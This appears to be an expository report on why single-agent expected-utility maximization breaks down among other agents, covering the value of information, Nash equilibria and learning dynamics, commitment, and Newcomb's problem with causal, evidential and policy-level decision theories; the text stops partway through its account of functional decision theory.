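# Where single-agent optimization breaks down when the environment contains other agents

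## What an ordinary maximization problem assumes

Optimization means choosing the best available option by some measure. The standard model in economics, engineering and the philosophy of rational choice has a single agent. The agent has a list of possible actions, some idea of what each would lead to, and a number for how good each result would be, and it picks the action with the highest number. A driver choosing a route and a farmer choosing a crop both fit this model.

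Much of a real agent's environment consists of other agents. They make their own choices, predict what the agent will do, sometimes simulate it, and change their behavior when someone publishes a forecast about them. Game theory, decision theory, economics and learning theory have each found cases where the single-agent model fails when other agents are present. The model's assumptions are easiest to see in a case where it works well.

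### Acts, states and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The walker has two possible acts, which make up the *choice set*. The world has two possible states, rain and no rain, which are by definition outside the walker's control. Each act leads to an outcome in each state, and a number called a utility measures how much the walker likes that outcome.

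| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The *expected utility* of an act *a* is the average of its utilities across the states *s*, weighted by probability:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

Leaving the umbrella gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking it gives 5 in any weather, so the walker should take it. Expected utility is the *objective* here, the quantity to maximize. Mathematicians call the option that maximizes the objective the "argmax." In this problem, the maximum is 5 and the argmax is "take the umbrella."

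The best choice depends on how far apart the utilities are, as well as on their order. Suppose the walker puts getting wet at 2, carrying an umbrella at 4 and walking dry and unencumbered at 8. The order is the same as before, but now leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the book that founded game theory, derives utilities from choices between gambles. Suppose someone likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than milk, and can have either coffee for certain or a gamble that yields tea with probability α and milk otherwise. If milk counts as 0 and tea as 1, the utility of coffee is the value of α at which they don't care which they get.

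Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms. Among other things, the person must be able to compare any two prospects, must not prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and must treat a gamble whose prizes are other gambles as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall odds. The person then ranks gambles by expected utility, and the numbers are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The axioms don't limit what the person cares about, so a philanthropist can maximize expected utility as well as a miser can.

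Often the right act depends on what the agent has seen. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each act in each situation, as distinct from the act the agent ends up performing. Suppose the walker hears a weather forecast that is right 80% of the time, in both wet and dry weather. Without randomizing, the walker has four possible policies. Their expected utilities are 6 for following the forecast, 5 for always taking the umbrella, 4 for never taking it, and 3 for doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests.

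### The assumptions

The umbrella problem satisfies at least five assumptions so naturally that hardly anyone would think to state them.

1. **The agent sets its own variables, and the rest follows fixed statistical laws.** This is the position of Robinson Crusoe alone on his island, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's comparison. Bad weather is a nuisance to him, but he can average over it. In the formula above, P(s) is the same number whichever act the agent is considering.

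2. **The environment responds to the act and not to the policy behind it.** Rain soaks a walker without an umbrella, whether the walker forgot it, tossed a coin or did the sums. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this kind of environment to a video game, which is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen. The player's reasons for pressing a button are not an input.

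3. **A forecast leaves its object alone.** A meteorologist who announces a 60% chance of rain makes rain neither more nor less likely. The announcement may well change how many people carry umbrellas, but it was a forecast of the rain and not of the umbrellas.

4. **The agent's model can contain the truth.** A Bayesian learner starts with a collection of hypotheses about how the world works and discards those that the evidence contradicts. The standard guarantees for this procedure need a correct hypothesis somewhere in the collection. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, goes about as far as one can in meeting the requirement. It gives some initial weight to every environment that a computer program could produce, and more weight to shorter programs.

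5. **The agent stands outside what it models.** The walker's model covers clouds and umbrellas and leaves out the walker's own deliberation. AIXI is an outsider in a stricter sense, since no computer program can carry out its calculations, and so none of the environments it considers could have AIXI in it. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic," as opposed to "embedded" agents, which are part of the world they reason about.

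### What follows for coin tosses, options and information

A single agent under these assumptions never needs to randomize, because an average cannot exceed the largest of the values averaged. If the walker takes the umbrella with probability q, the expected utility is 5q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + q, which is largest at q = 1. *Optimal feedback control under stepwise equilibration and partial observation* (2026) uses the same argument for costs, where an average cannot be lower than the smallest value.

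The result also holds for long sequences of decisions. In a Markov decision process, the current state and act determine the probability of each possible next state. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) restates the classical theorem that, when there are finitely many states and acts and later costs count for less, some deterministic policy that applies the same rule at every step is optimal. The theorem requires a single objective, because an agent trying to keep two separate costs low can sometimes toss a coin to reach a compromise that no deterministic policy can match.

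It also requires a modest amount of memory. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studies decision trees in which the agent cannot tell certain positions apart. Some deterministic strategy is still optimal as long as no path takes the agent through two positions it cannot tell apart.

An extra option never hurts either. Dean (2022), in *Preference for Commitment*, proves this with two cases. The agent gains by taking the new option if it is better than everything already on the menu, and otherwise ignores it and loses nothing. Offering the walker a raincoat worth 6 in rain and 7 in dry weather raises the best attainable expected utility from 5 to 6.4, while offering one worth 4 in all weathers leaves it at 5.

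In *Temptation*, Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011) write that a standard expected utility maximizer values a menu x at the utility of its best item, W(x) = max u(p) over the items p in x. Removing an item can never raise the value of the best one, so a dieter who would rather eat at a restaurant that doesn't serve burgers is not a maximizer in this sense.

Much the same reasoning shows that free information can't leave an agent worse off, since the agent can always adopt a policy that ignores it. The walker reaches 6 with the 80% forecast and 7 with a perfect one. A forecast that is right only 60% of the time leaves the walker at 5, the same as with no forecast.

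The general proof is short. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, takes it from a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good and finds earlier versions in L. J. Savage's work and in two unpublished manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Let g(k, j) be the amount that seeing result k and then doing act j contributes to expected utility. An agent who chooses before seeing the result has to pick one act for all results, and an agent who looks first can pick a different act for each:

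Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

With the 80% forecast, a report of rain contributes 2.8 if the walker takes the umbrella and 0.8 if not, while a report of dry weather contributes 2.2 with the umbrella and 3.2 without it. Choosing the better act for each report gives 2.8 + 3.2 = 6. Committing to one act gives at best 2.8 + 2.2 = 5. The two totals are equal only when the same act is best whatever the report.

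Skyrms notes that the proof assumes the agent expects to update its beliefs correctly and then to choose the best act by the updated beliefs. It also assumes that finding out doesn't change the relevant facts. Skyrms illustrates how this last assumption can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it.

The statistician David Blackwell proved a related theorem, that adding noise to a signal can never help a Bayesian who faces only nature. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) starts from this theorem. If someone reverses one in three of the 80% forecaster's reports at random, the forecast becomes 60% accurate and the walker drops from 6 back to 5. Blackwell also proved the converse, that adding noise is the only kind of change to a signal that can never help,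 whatever the decision at stake.

The most that information can help depends on the structure of the problem. Berker and colleagues measure the gain as a ratio and look for its maximum across all nonnegative payoffs. For a buyer who cannot tell a good used car from a bad one, that maximum is 2. The walker's problem has the same structure and therefore the same maximum, and a perfect forecast raises the walker's result from 5 to 7, a ratio of 1.4.

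### Games and fixed points

A game is a formal model of an interactive situation. *Game theory*, in the Encyclopedia of Information Systems, describes a game by listing the players, their preferences, their information, the actions open to them and how these influence the outcome. A game with one player is a decision problem, and everything above applies to it. In a game with more players, a *best response* is a choice that maximizes a player's payoff with the others' choices held fixed. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which each choice is a best response to the rest.

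The most famous example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its name comes from a story about two prisoners, each of whom can keep quiet (cooperate with the other) or inform (defect). Neither sees the other's choice before making their own. The payoffs here are chosen for easy arithmetic, with one's own payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

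Defecting is the best response to a cooperator, since it yields 5 instead of 3, and also to a defector, since it yields 1 instead of 0. So the only Nash equilibrium has both players defecting, for a payoff of 1 each. If both cooperated, they would get 3 each, but that is not an equilibrium because either player could gain 2 by defecting.

An equilibrium is an example of a *fixed point*, an input that a function returns unchanged. The function that halves a number and then adds 1 has the fixed point 2, while the function that only adds 1 has none. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point if the function is continuous, meaning that it makes no jumps, and maps a region back into itself, where the region is bounded, includes its own edges and has no holes or dents. In one dimension this is almost obvious. A curve drawn from the left side of a square to the right side without lifting the pen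 must touch or cross the diagonal, where output equals input. If the pen can be lifted, the curve can jump over the diagonal, and the function may have no fixed point.

In *Equilibrium points in n person games* (1950), John Nash used a fixed-point theorem to prove that equilibria exist. He considered the mapping from each combination of strategies to the set of combinations that are best responses to it. Because this set can contain more than one combination, he used Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to mappings that return a set of points. The theorem implies that some combination is a best response to itself, which makes it an equilibrium. The proof covers every game with finitely many players and actions, as long as players may randomize. Without randomizing, the available strategies are isolated points, so the theorem doesn't apply, because it requires a connected region.

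### Two senses of the best policy

The fields that study agents among other agents use different notation. To compare their results, this report uses a common notation that is not standard in any of them. Let V(p, r) be the expected payoff of acting by policy p when the environment responds to policy r. Normally p and r are the same policy, the one the agent has. Separating them lets us consider the payoff of acting by a new policy while the environment still responds to the old one.

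A *best policy* is a policy p that maximizes V(p, p), which accounts for the environment's response to each policy. A *self-consistent policy* is a policy p for which q = p maximizes V(q, p), so no other policy would do better if the environment's response to p stayed fixed. Finding a best policy is still a maximization problem, but finding a self-consistent one requires finding a fixed point, a policy that is among the best replies to the response it causes.

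If the environment responds only to acts, V(p, r) depends only on p, so we can write it as v(p). A best policy then maximizes v(p), and a self-consistent policy maximizes v(q) over q, which is the same problem. If p is the walker's probability of taking the umbrella, V(p, r) = 4 + p for every r, so p = 1 is both best and self-consistent. The best and self-consistent policies also coincide in the Prisoner's Dilemma against someone who cooperates with a fixed probability c no matter what kind of player they face. For a player who cooperates with probability p, V(p, r) = 1 + 4c − (1 + c)p, which doesn't depend on r either, so always defecting (p = 0) is both best and self-consistent.

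## When the result depends on choices that others control

A player can treat a partner who cooperates with a fixed probability much like the weather. But most partners, competitors and customers have their own aims, and what they do depends on what they expect everyone else to do.

### Crusoe and the trader

Von Neumann and Morgenstern begin their case for a theory of games by comparing Crusoe, alone on his island, with a trader among other traders. Crusoe may need a long calculation to find the best use of his goods, but the difficulty is only technical. The trader also wants the best result for himself, but other people set some of the variables in the function he is trying to maximize, and they are trying to maximize different functions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern call this "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems" rather than a maximum problem.

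Suppose two firms bottle the same mineral water at no cost. If firm 1 sells x units and firm 2 sells y, the price is 12 − x − y, so firm 1 earns x(12 − x − y) and firm 2 earns y(12 − x − y). If firm 1 knew y, it could solve an ordinary maximization problem and sell (12 − y)/2 units. That is 6 units if firm 2 sells nothing and 2 units if firm 2 sells 8, but firm 1 cannot find out y by studying its own profit function.

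Von Neumann and Morgenstern argue against treating y as a random quantity and averaging over it, as Crusoe does with rain, because the other participants are following rational principles too. Firm 2 chooses y based on what it expects x to be, and that expectation depends on what it thinks firm 1 expects y to be. Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty face the same regress when each tries to guess where the other will get off his train. Many Bayesians would answer that firm 1 can still assign a probability to a rival's choice, as it can to any other uncertain event. But firm 1 has no fixed statistical law from which to derive that probability.

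Seeking the greatest good of the greatest number doesn't help either. Von Neumann and Morgenstern point out that, taken literally, this means maximizing several functions at once, and in general they don't peak in the same place. Maximizing the firms' total profit instead would have each firm sell 3 units and earn 18, but neither firm is trying to maximize the total.

Adding a second person to Crusoe's island changes the kind of problem he has, whereas adding more goods only makes his calculation longer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern hoped that the problem would become simpler again with very many participants, just as a gas of 10²⁵ particles is easier to describe than a solar system. Each trader's influence might become negligible, so that everyone would face fixed prices and could optimize alone, as Crusoe does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered this unproven because traders can form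 cartels and unions, which leaves the important decisions to a few large groups.

### From a maximum to a fixed point

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, assumed that each player acts independently, without communicating or forming coalitions, and looked for an equilibrium instead of a maximum. For the two firms, an equilibrium must satisfy both x = (12 − y)/2 and y = (12 − x)/2. The only solution is 4 units each, which gives each firm a profit of 16.

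Nash's 1951 existence proof needs only Brouwer's theorem, not Kakutani's, and it uses a mapping that one can follow by hand. For each player and each act, work out how much the player would gain by switching to that act while the others stay put, and count losses as zero. Then add each act's gain to its probability and rescale:

p′(a) = (p(a) + gain(a)) / (1 + Σ_b gain(b))

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, suppose both players start by cooperating. Each would gain 2 by defecting, so the probability of cooperating falls from 1 to 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. Each would then gain 4/9 by defecting, and the next step lowers the probability to 3/13.

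At an equilibrium no player gains by switching acts, so the mapping leaves the combination unchanged. Conversely, every fixed point is an equilibrium. Each player uses at least one act that does no better than the player's average, so switching to that act gains nothing. If some other act offered a gain, the rescaling would shrink the first act's probability, and the combination would not be a fixed point. The mapping is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point, which is therefore an equilibrium.

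The solutions of a maximization problem all have the same value, but a game's equilibria can give a player different payoffs. In one of Nash's examples, two players each choose between two options, and both get 1 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. Matching on either option is an equilibrium. So is each player tossing a fair coin, which gives each an expected payoff of −4.5. Nash called this game unsolvable because the players can't combine parts of different equilibria. If one follows the first matching equilibrium and the other follows the second, both get −10. He defined a player's upper and lower values as the most and least the player gets in any equilibrium, here 1 and −4.5, and said that the game has a value for the player only when the two are equal.

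In another example, one equilibrium gives the players payoffs of 1 and 2, and another gives them 2 and 1. Nash reported that empirical tests showed a tendency toward the first, which the definition of equilibrium does not explain.

The existence proof also doesn't give the players a way to reach an equilibrium. Repeating Nash's mapping works in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can cycle in other games, as Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*.

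### Two players who circle forever

The simplest way for a single agent to look for a maximum is gradient ascent, which means changing each variable in the direction that raises the objective. The objective keeps rising until the agent stops, so the agent can never return to an earlier point, where the objective was lower.

Now suppose that player 1 controls x and gets u₁ = xy, while player 2 controls y and gets u₂ = −xy, with x and y between −1 and 1. This is the game of matching pennies. Each player shows a coin, and player 1 wins a unit from player 2 if the coins match and loses one if they don't. If player 1 shows heads with probability p, then x = 2p − 1, and y is defined the same way for player 2. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

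If each player climbs the gradient of their own payoff, then

dx/dt = ∂u₁/∂x = y

dy/dt = ∂u₂/∂y = −x

The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2xy − 2xy = 0, so the pair stays at the same distance and circles the equilibrium once every 2π units of time. Player 1's own movement always raises u₁, at the rate y², but player 2's movement lowers it at the rate x². As a result, u₁ falls whenever x² is greater than y², which is half the time.

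Taking separate steps makes the pair spiral outward, because each step of size η multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, a hundred steps increase the distance from 1 to about 1.64.

The average position over a full circle is the equilibrium, although the pair never reaches it. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) surveys many results of this kind. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the long-run averages of a learning rule can converge while its step-by-step behavior is periodic or even chaotic.

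Some methods do converge in zero-sum games. In the extra-gradient method, for example, the players work out where an ordinary step would take them both, then step from their current position using the gradients at that predicted point. In the xy game with step size η, this multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴ at each step. With η = 0.1, a hundred steps reduce a distance of 1 to about 0.61. Interest in such methods grew with generative adversarial networks, in which engineers train two neural networks against each other.

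### When a game is one maximization after all

In some games, a single function can replace all the players' separate objectives. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley named these *potential games* in 1996. A potential is a function P of everyone's choices such that, whenever one player changes their choice, P changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. A player who increases their own payoff therefore increases P by the same amount. If there are finitely many combinations of choices and the players take turns making improvements, they must eventually stop at an equilibrium, because P rises every time.

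With two players who choose numbers from intervals and have smooth payoffs, a potential exists exactly when the cross-derivatives are equal:

∂²u₁/∂x∂y = ∂²u₂/∂x∂y

In words, a change in y must alter player 1's incentive to raise x by the same amount, and in the same direction, as an equal change in x alters player 2's incentive to raise y. The mineral-water market meets this condition, since both derivatives are −1. Its potential is P = 12x + 12y − x² − y² − xy, which is largest at the equilibrium of 4 units each. The xy game doesn't meet it, since its derivatives are 1 and −1. No function could keep rising along the players' paths in that game, because the paths return to where they began.

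Even when a potential exists, it may be something no one wants to maximize. The two firms behave as if one agent were maximizing P, and each earns 16. If they each sold 3 units, P would be lower, but each firm would earn 18.

### Can players find their way to an equilibrium?

One simple rule fails in the xy game, but a better rule might succeed. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, asked why nobody had found a sensible adjustment rule that always leads to equilibrium. They call a rule *uncoupled* if each player's adjustment can depend on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Gradient ascent and moving toward a best response are both uncoupled. The restriction is natural because it is usually easier to see what people do than why they do it.

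The theorem covers smooth, deterministic, continuous-time rules that depend only on the current strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell consider families in which every game has exactly one equilibrium. They require a rule to converge to that equilibrium from every starting point and to make it stable, meaning that every eigenvalue of the linearized system there has a negative real part. They construct games such that, if a family contains one of them and all the games close to it, no uncoupled rule can meet both requirements in every game in the family.

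One of their proofs uses a game with three players around a table. Each chooses A or B and wants to differ from the next player. Player i gets aᵢ for choosing A when the next player chooses B, 1 for choosing B when the next player chooses A, and 0 for matching. All the aᵢ are close to 1. In equilibrium, player 1 must choose A with probability a₃/(1 + a₃), because player 3 is willing to randomize only at that probability. So player 1's equilibrium strategy depends on player 3's payoffs, which player 1's rule cannot use.

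Now suppose players 2 and 3 are each tossing a fair coin, and a₁ = a₂ = 1. For each probability near 1/2 that player 1 might use, some value of a₃ makes the combination an equilibrium, so player 1 must keep that probability unchanged in that game. An uncoupled rule treats all these games alike, so player 1 must also keep each of these probabilities unchanged in the game where a₃ = 1. In that game, nothing brings player 1 back to 1/2 after a small deviation. The same argument applies to the other two players, so the diagonal entries of the matrix that describes the linearized system are all zero. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of these entries, so it is also zero, but it would have to be negative if the equilibrium were stable.

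The proof doesn't assume that players try to improve their payoffs, so the failure to converge comes entirely from their not knowing one another's payoffs. A rule that used everyone's payoff functions could compute the equilibrium and move directly to it. Uncoupled rules do converge in two-person zero-sum games and in two-person potential games, where a player's own payoffs give information about the other's. They can also reach *correlated equilibria*, in which a shared signal such as a traffic light recommends an act to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, not entirely seriously, a conservation law under which either the equilibrium concept or the process that leads to it must involve some coordination. They also mention a parallel for markets, where no process always brings prices to equilibrium if each good's price adjusts without regard to conditions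 in the markets for other goods.

*Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, shows that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can, with probability 1, find an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, whenever the game has one. Remembering only the last period is not enough in general, as Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026) recount in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*.

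The search can take a very long time, though. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) shows that in games where each of n players has two actions, any uncoupled process needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with n, even to get within some fixed distance of equilibrium payoffs. A learning rule that works in one game may also fail in a similar one. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes two four-player games that have the same payoff matrices and the same equilibrium but differ in whose choices affect whom. A rule that anticipates where play is heading can reach the equilibrium in one game but not the other.

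Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong add a quantum case where even responding to a known opponent is hard. One player's dominant strategy is a quantum state, and the other's best response is a kind of mirror image of that state. No physical device can produce the mirror image of an unknown state, so a player without memory fails in at least one of four such games. Two bits of memory are enough for these four games, because the player can guess which game it is and test the guess. No finite memory is enough if the state can be any pure state of a qubit.

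All this leaves open whether players who know each other's payoffs can always reach equilibrium. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, dropped the requirement that the rule be uncoupled and kept three conditions:

- The rule is continuous and deterministic, and the current strategies determine the next ones.
- The players never move away from a Nash equilibrium once they are at one.
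- Some continuous function of the players' strategies falls along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria.

The function in the last condition is a *Lyapunov function*. It works like height for water running down into a lake, so the condition in effect requires the players to move jointly downhill on a single landscape. Milionis and colleagues prove that for one particular game, with two players and three acts each, no rule meets all three conditions.

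The game has many ties. For example, if the column player chooses the middle column, every row pays the row player 0. These ties make the equilibria form a closed loop instead of isolated points. The space of all strategies has no holes, so one can stretch a sheet across the loop. If every path ran downhill to the loop, then following the rule for long enough would carry the whole sheet into a thin tube around the loop. The sheet's edge wouldn't move, since it consists of equilibria, so the sheet would still span the loop while lying entirely inside the tube. That is impossible because the tube has a hole in the middle.

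Biggar and colleagues stress that the theorem allows some rules that lead to an equilibrium from every starting point in every game. For example, the players can pick one equilibrium and move straight toward it. In the game with the loop, this breaks the third condition, because players who are very close to one equilibrium may move away to another at the same height. In games without such ties, the equilibria are isolated and the rule meets all three conditions. The theorem also doesn't cover random rules. Players who keep jumping to random strategies will eventually land close to an equilibrium, although this may take exponentially long.

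The theorem extends to approximate equilibria, in which no one can gain more than a small amount by switching. If approximate equilibria must also be resting places, the impossibility still holds after small changes to the payoffs, so it doesn't depend on exact ties. The 2022 paper by Milionis and colleagues gives a tolerance of up to about 0.09 for payoffs scaled between 0 and 1.

Walking straight to an equilibrium requires knowing where one is, and computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm can find one in every game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this is the real obstacle, and that no rule whose steps are quick to compute leads to equilibrium in every game unless a fast algorithm for finding equilibria exists. Such a rule might still need exponentially many steps, so the conjecture doesn't follow from the difficulty of finding equilibria. The general conjecture is open,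 but they prove it for rules that walk straight to an equilibrium. One step of such a rule gives a line with an equilibrium on it, and they have a fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium on a given line.

*From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) proposes replacing equilibrium, as the solution of a game played with a given learning rule, with the set of states to which the rule keeps returning, allowing for arbitrarily small errors. In the xy game with gradient ascent, that set includes every pair (x, y), since every pair lies on a circle.

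### Gaining by giving up options

Adding an option can't hurt a lone maximizer, and neither can free information. Tossing a coin can't help one either. With other players present, all three of these results fail. Mehta, in *Stackelberg Eq. & Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides, uses a game between Alice, who chooses the row, and Bob, who chooses the column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
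| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up is better for Alice whatever Bob does. Bob can work this out, so he chooses Left, and each of them gets 1. If Alice could no longer choose Up, Bob would choose Right and she would get 2 instead of 1.

She can do better still by committing to a coin toss whose odds Bob knows. If she plays Up with probability p, Bob expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so he chooses Right as long as p is below 1/2. Alice then expects 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. This is 2.49 when p = 0.49, and 2.5 when p = 1/2 if Bob chooses Right when he is indifferent. Both are more than she would get by committing to Up, which gives her 1, or to Down, which gives her 2. The mixture does better because Bob chooses Right even though she sometimes plays Up, so she sometimes gets the 3 that she could never get by committing to Up.

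Alice's payoff V(p, r), when she plays Up with probability p and Bob responds to a probability r, is p if r is above 1/2 and 2 + p otherwise. Her best policy is p = 1/2, for a payoff of 2.5. Her only self-consistent policy is p = 1, for a payoff of 1, because she always gains by raising p while r stays fixed. The two senses of "best" therefore give different policies here. At p = 1/2 she would like to switch to Up and get 3, so announcing the policy is not enough. She has to be bound to it, and Bob has to know that she is. If she lost the option of playing Up without his knowledge, he would still choose Left and she would get 0.

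Heinrich von Stackelberg used the same idea in 1934 to study a market with two sellers. If firm 1 can commit to selling 6 units of mineral water, firm 2's best reply is 3 units, and firm 1 earns 18 instead of 16. Once firm 2 has chosen 3 units, firm 1 would prefer to cut its output to 4.5 and earn 20.25, so again the commitment must bind.

Commitment turns the leader's problem back into a maximization. For each column, Alice finds the mixture that is best for her among those that make that column a best response for Bob, and then she picks the best of the results. Each search is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. Committing to a single action can be much worse than randomizing. In matching pennies, a player who commits to heads loses every time, while one who commits to flipping a fair coin breaks even on average.

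### Information that leaves everyone worse off

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that public information can destroy the chance to share a risk. Suppose that one of two people will receive 100, with equal chances, and that each person's utility is the square root of the amount they receive. If they agree beforehand to split the money, each is sure of 50, which has a utility of √50 ≈ 7.07. If someone announces the winner before they can agree, the winner has no reason to share. Before the announcement, each person therefore has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, for an expected utility of 5. Both would pay to prevent the announcement, even though it is true and free, because they expect to be better off sharing the money.

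The result changes if only one of them learns who has won. Suppose the first person finds out in secret and the second is willing to split. The first person then refuses to split after winning and agrees to split after losing, for an expected utility of (10 + 7.07)/2 ≈ 8.54, compared with 7.07 from always splitting. But if the second person knows that the first has looked, an offer to split shows that the first has lost, so the second person turns it down and the first is left with an expected utility of 5.

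### Holding the others fixed

Strictly speaking, none of this contradicts the single-agent theorems. They are about V(p, r) as p varies with r fixed, and they hold for every value of r. If Bob's choice is fixed at Left, having Up available raises Alice's payoff from 0 to 1, and if it is fixed at Right, from 2 to 3. A coin toss doesn't beat her best act in either case. Likewise, knowing who will get the money can't hurt someone whose partner will agree to split regardless.

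But Bob chooses Left *because* Alice can choose Up. If he kept choosing Right after she regained that option, he would get 0 when he could have 1, since she is certain to choose Up. He would do that only if he had different preferences or was badly informed. When we compare having an option with not having it, we must include how the option affects what others do, which is why von Neumann and Morgenstern would not let the trader treat other people's choices as given.

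Other people's behavior does sometimes stay fixed. A small seller in a huge market can cut output without anyone adjusting to it, and someone who looks at the result in secret gains. But the secrecy has to be complete, because a partner who expects the other person to look will refuse to split, even if that person never does.

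## Being predicted: Newcomb's problem and three ways to value an act

Bob chose Left because he could work out that Alice would choose Up. Philosophers have studied a simpler version of Alice's problem for half a century. In that version, the other party has no stake in the outcome and only predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction.

### The problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player sees a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already studied her. If he expected her to take only the opaque box, he put the million in it, and otherwise he left it empty. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), his predictions have been right 99% of the time. The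 player knows all this and cares only about the money.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column. Yet about 99% of players who take only the opaque box leave with $1 million, while about 99% of those who take both leave with $1,000.

Nozick presented this as a clash between the principle of maximizing expected utility and the principle of *dominance*, which forbids choosing an act when another does better in every state. In the umbrella problem the two principles can't clash, because an act that does better in every state also has the higher average, as long as both averages use the same weights.

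The player in Newcomb's problem can calculate expected utility with either of two sets of probabilities. The first uses her probability that the opaque box is full, which is the same for both acts because the money is already in place or already missing. The second uses the probability that the box is full *given* what she does, which is 0.99 if she takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both. The rule "maximize expected utility" doesn't specify which set to use. This omission doesn't matter when someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because the probability of rain is the same in both sets.

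Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) objected that the dominance argument assumes the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, but in Newcomb's problem they aren't. People who take both boxes reply that causal independence is enough, because the predictor has already acted and nothing the player does now can change what the boxes contain.

Philosophers are still split on Newcomb's problem. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020 show 39% of 1,071 philosophers favoring both boxes and 31% favoring one, with most of the rest giving some other answer or none. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, which breaks the answers down by field, shows a much wider gap among decision theorists, with 73% taking both boxes and 21% taking one, although only 48 were surveyed.

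### Three formulas

**Causal decision theory** values an act by what it would cause:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(a)) · U(a, s)

The notation do(*a*), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the act to *a*, recalculating whatever the act causes, and leaving everything else alone. The act doesn't cause the contents of the opaque box, so the box has the same probability *m* of being full whichever act the player chooses. Taking only the opaque box is worth 1,000,000*m* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*m* + 1,000, so the player takes both whatever *m* is.

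The causal reasoner uses the umbrella formula unchanged. She still assumes that the probability of a state doesn't depend on the act, at least for states the act can't influence, and this lets her keep dominance reasoning. But she gives up the usual expectation that people who maximize will end up at least as rich as people who don't.

**Evidential decision theory** values an act by what one should expect on learning that one had performed it:

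EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

Taking one box is now worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the player takes one. A much less accurate predictor would lead to the same choice. If the predictor is right with probability *k* about both kinds of player, taking one box is worth $1,000,000*k* and taking both is worth $1,000,000(1 − *k*) + $1,000. The first is larger when 2,000,000*k* > 1,001,000, or *k* > 0.5005. An evidential reasoner is therefore indifferent at 50.05% accuracy, and at 51% taking one box is worth $510,000 compared with $491,000 for both.

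The evidential reasoner drops the assumption that state probabilities are the same for every act. She still judges acts one at a time, after taking into account everything she has observed.

**Policy-level theories** evaluate the rule that produces the act. The programmer Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* in 2009. It tells the agent to find the policy π that maximizes

Σₛ P(s | π) · U(π, s)

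and then to do whatever π prescribes for the situation she is in. Here P stands for the probabilities she had before she observed anything, and she doesn't revise them when she learns which situation she is in. *Functional decision theory*, from Yudkowsky and Soares, is a close relative. Its agent treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function. She asks what would happen if that function gave a different output for her present observations, and she lets everything that depends on the output change with it. The predictor's model of her depends on it, much as two calculators on opposite sides of the world both depend on what 6288 + 1048 comes to.

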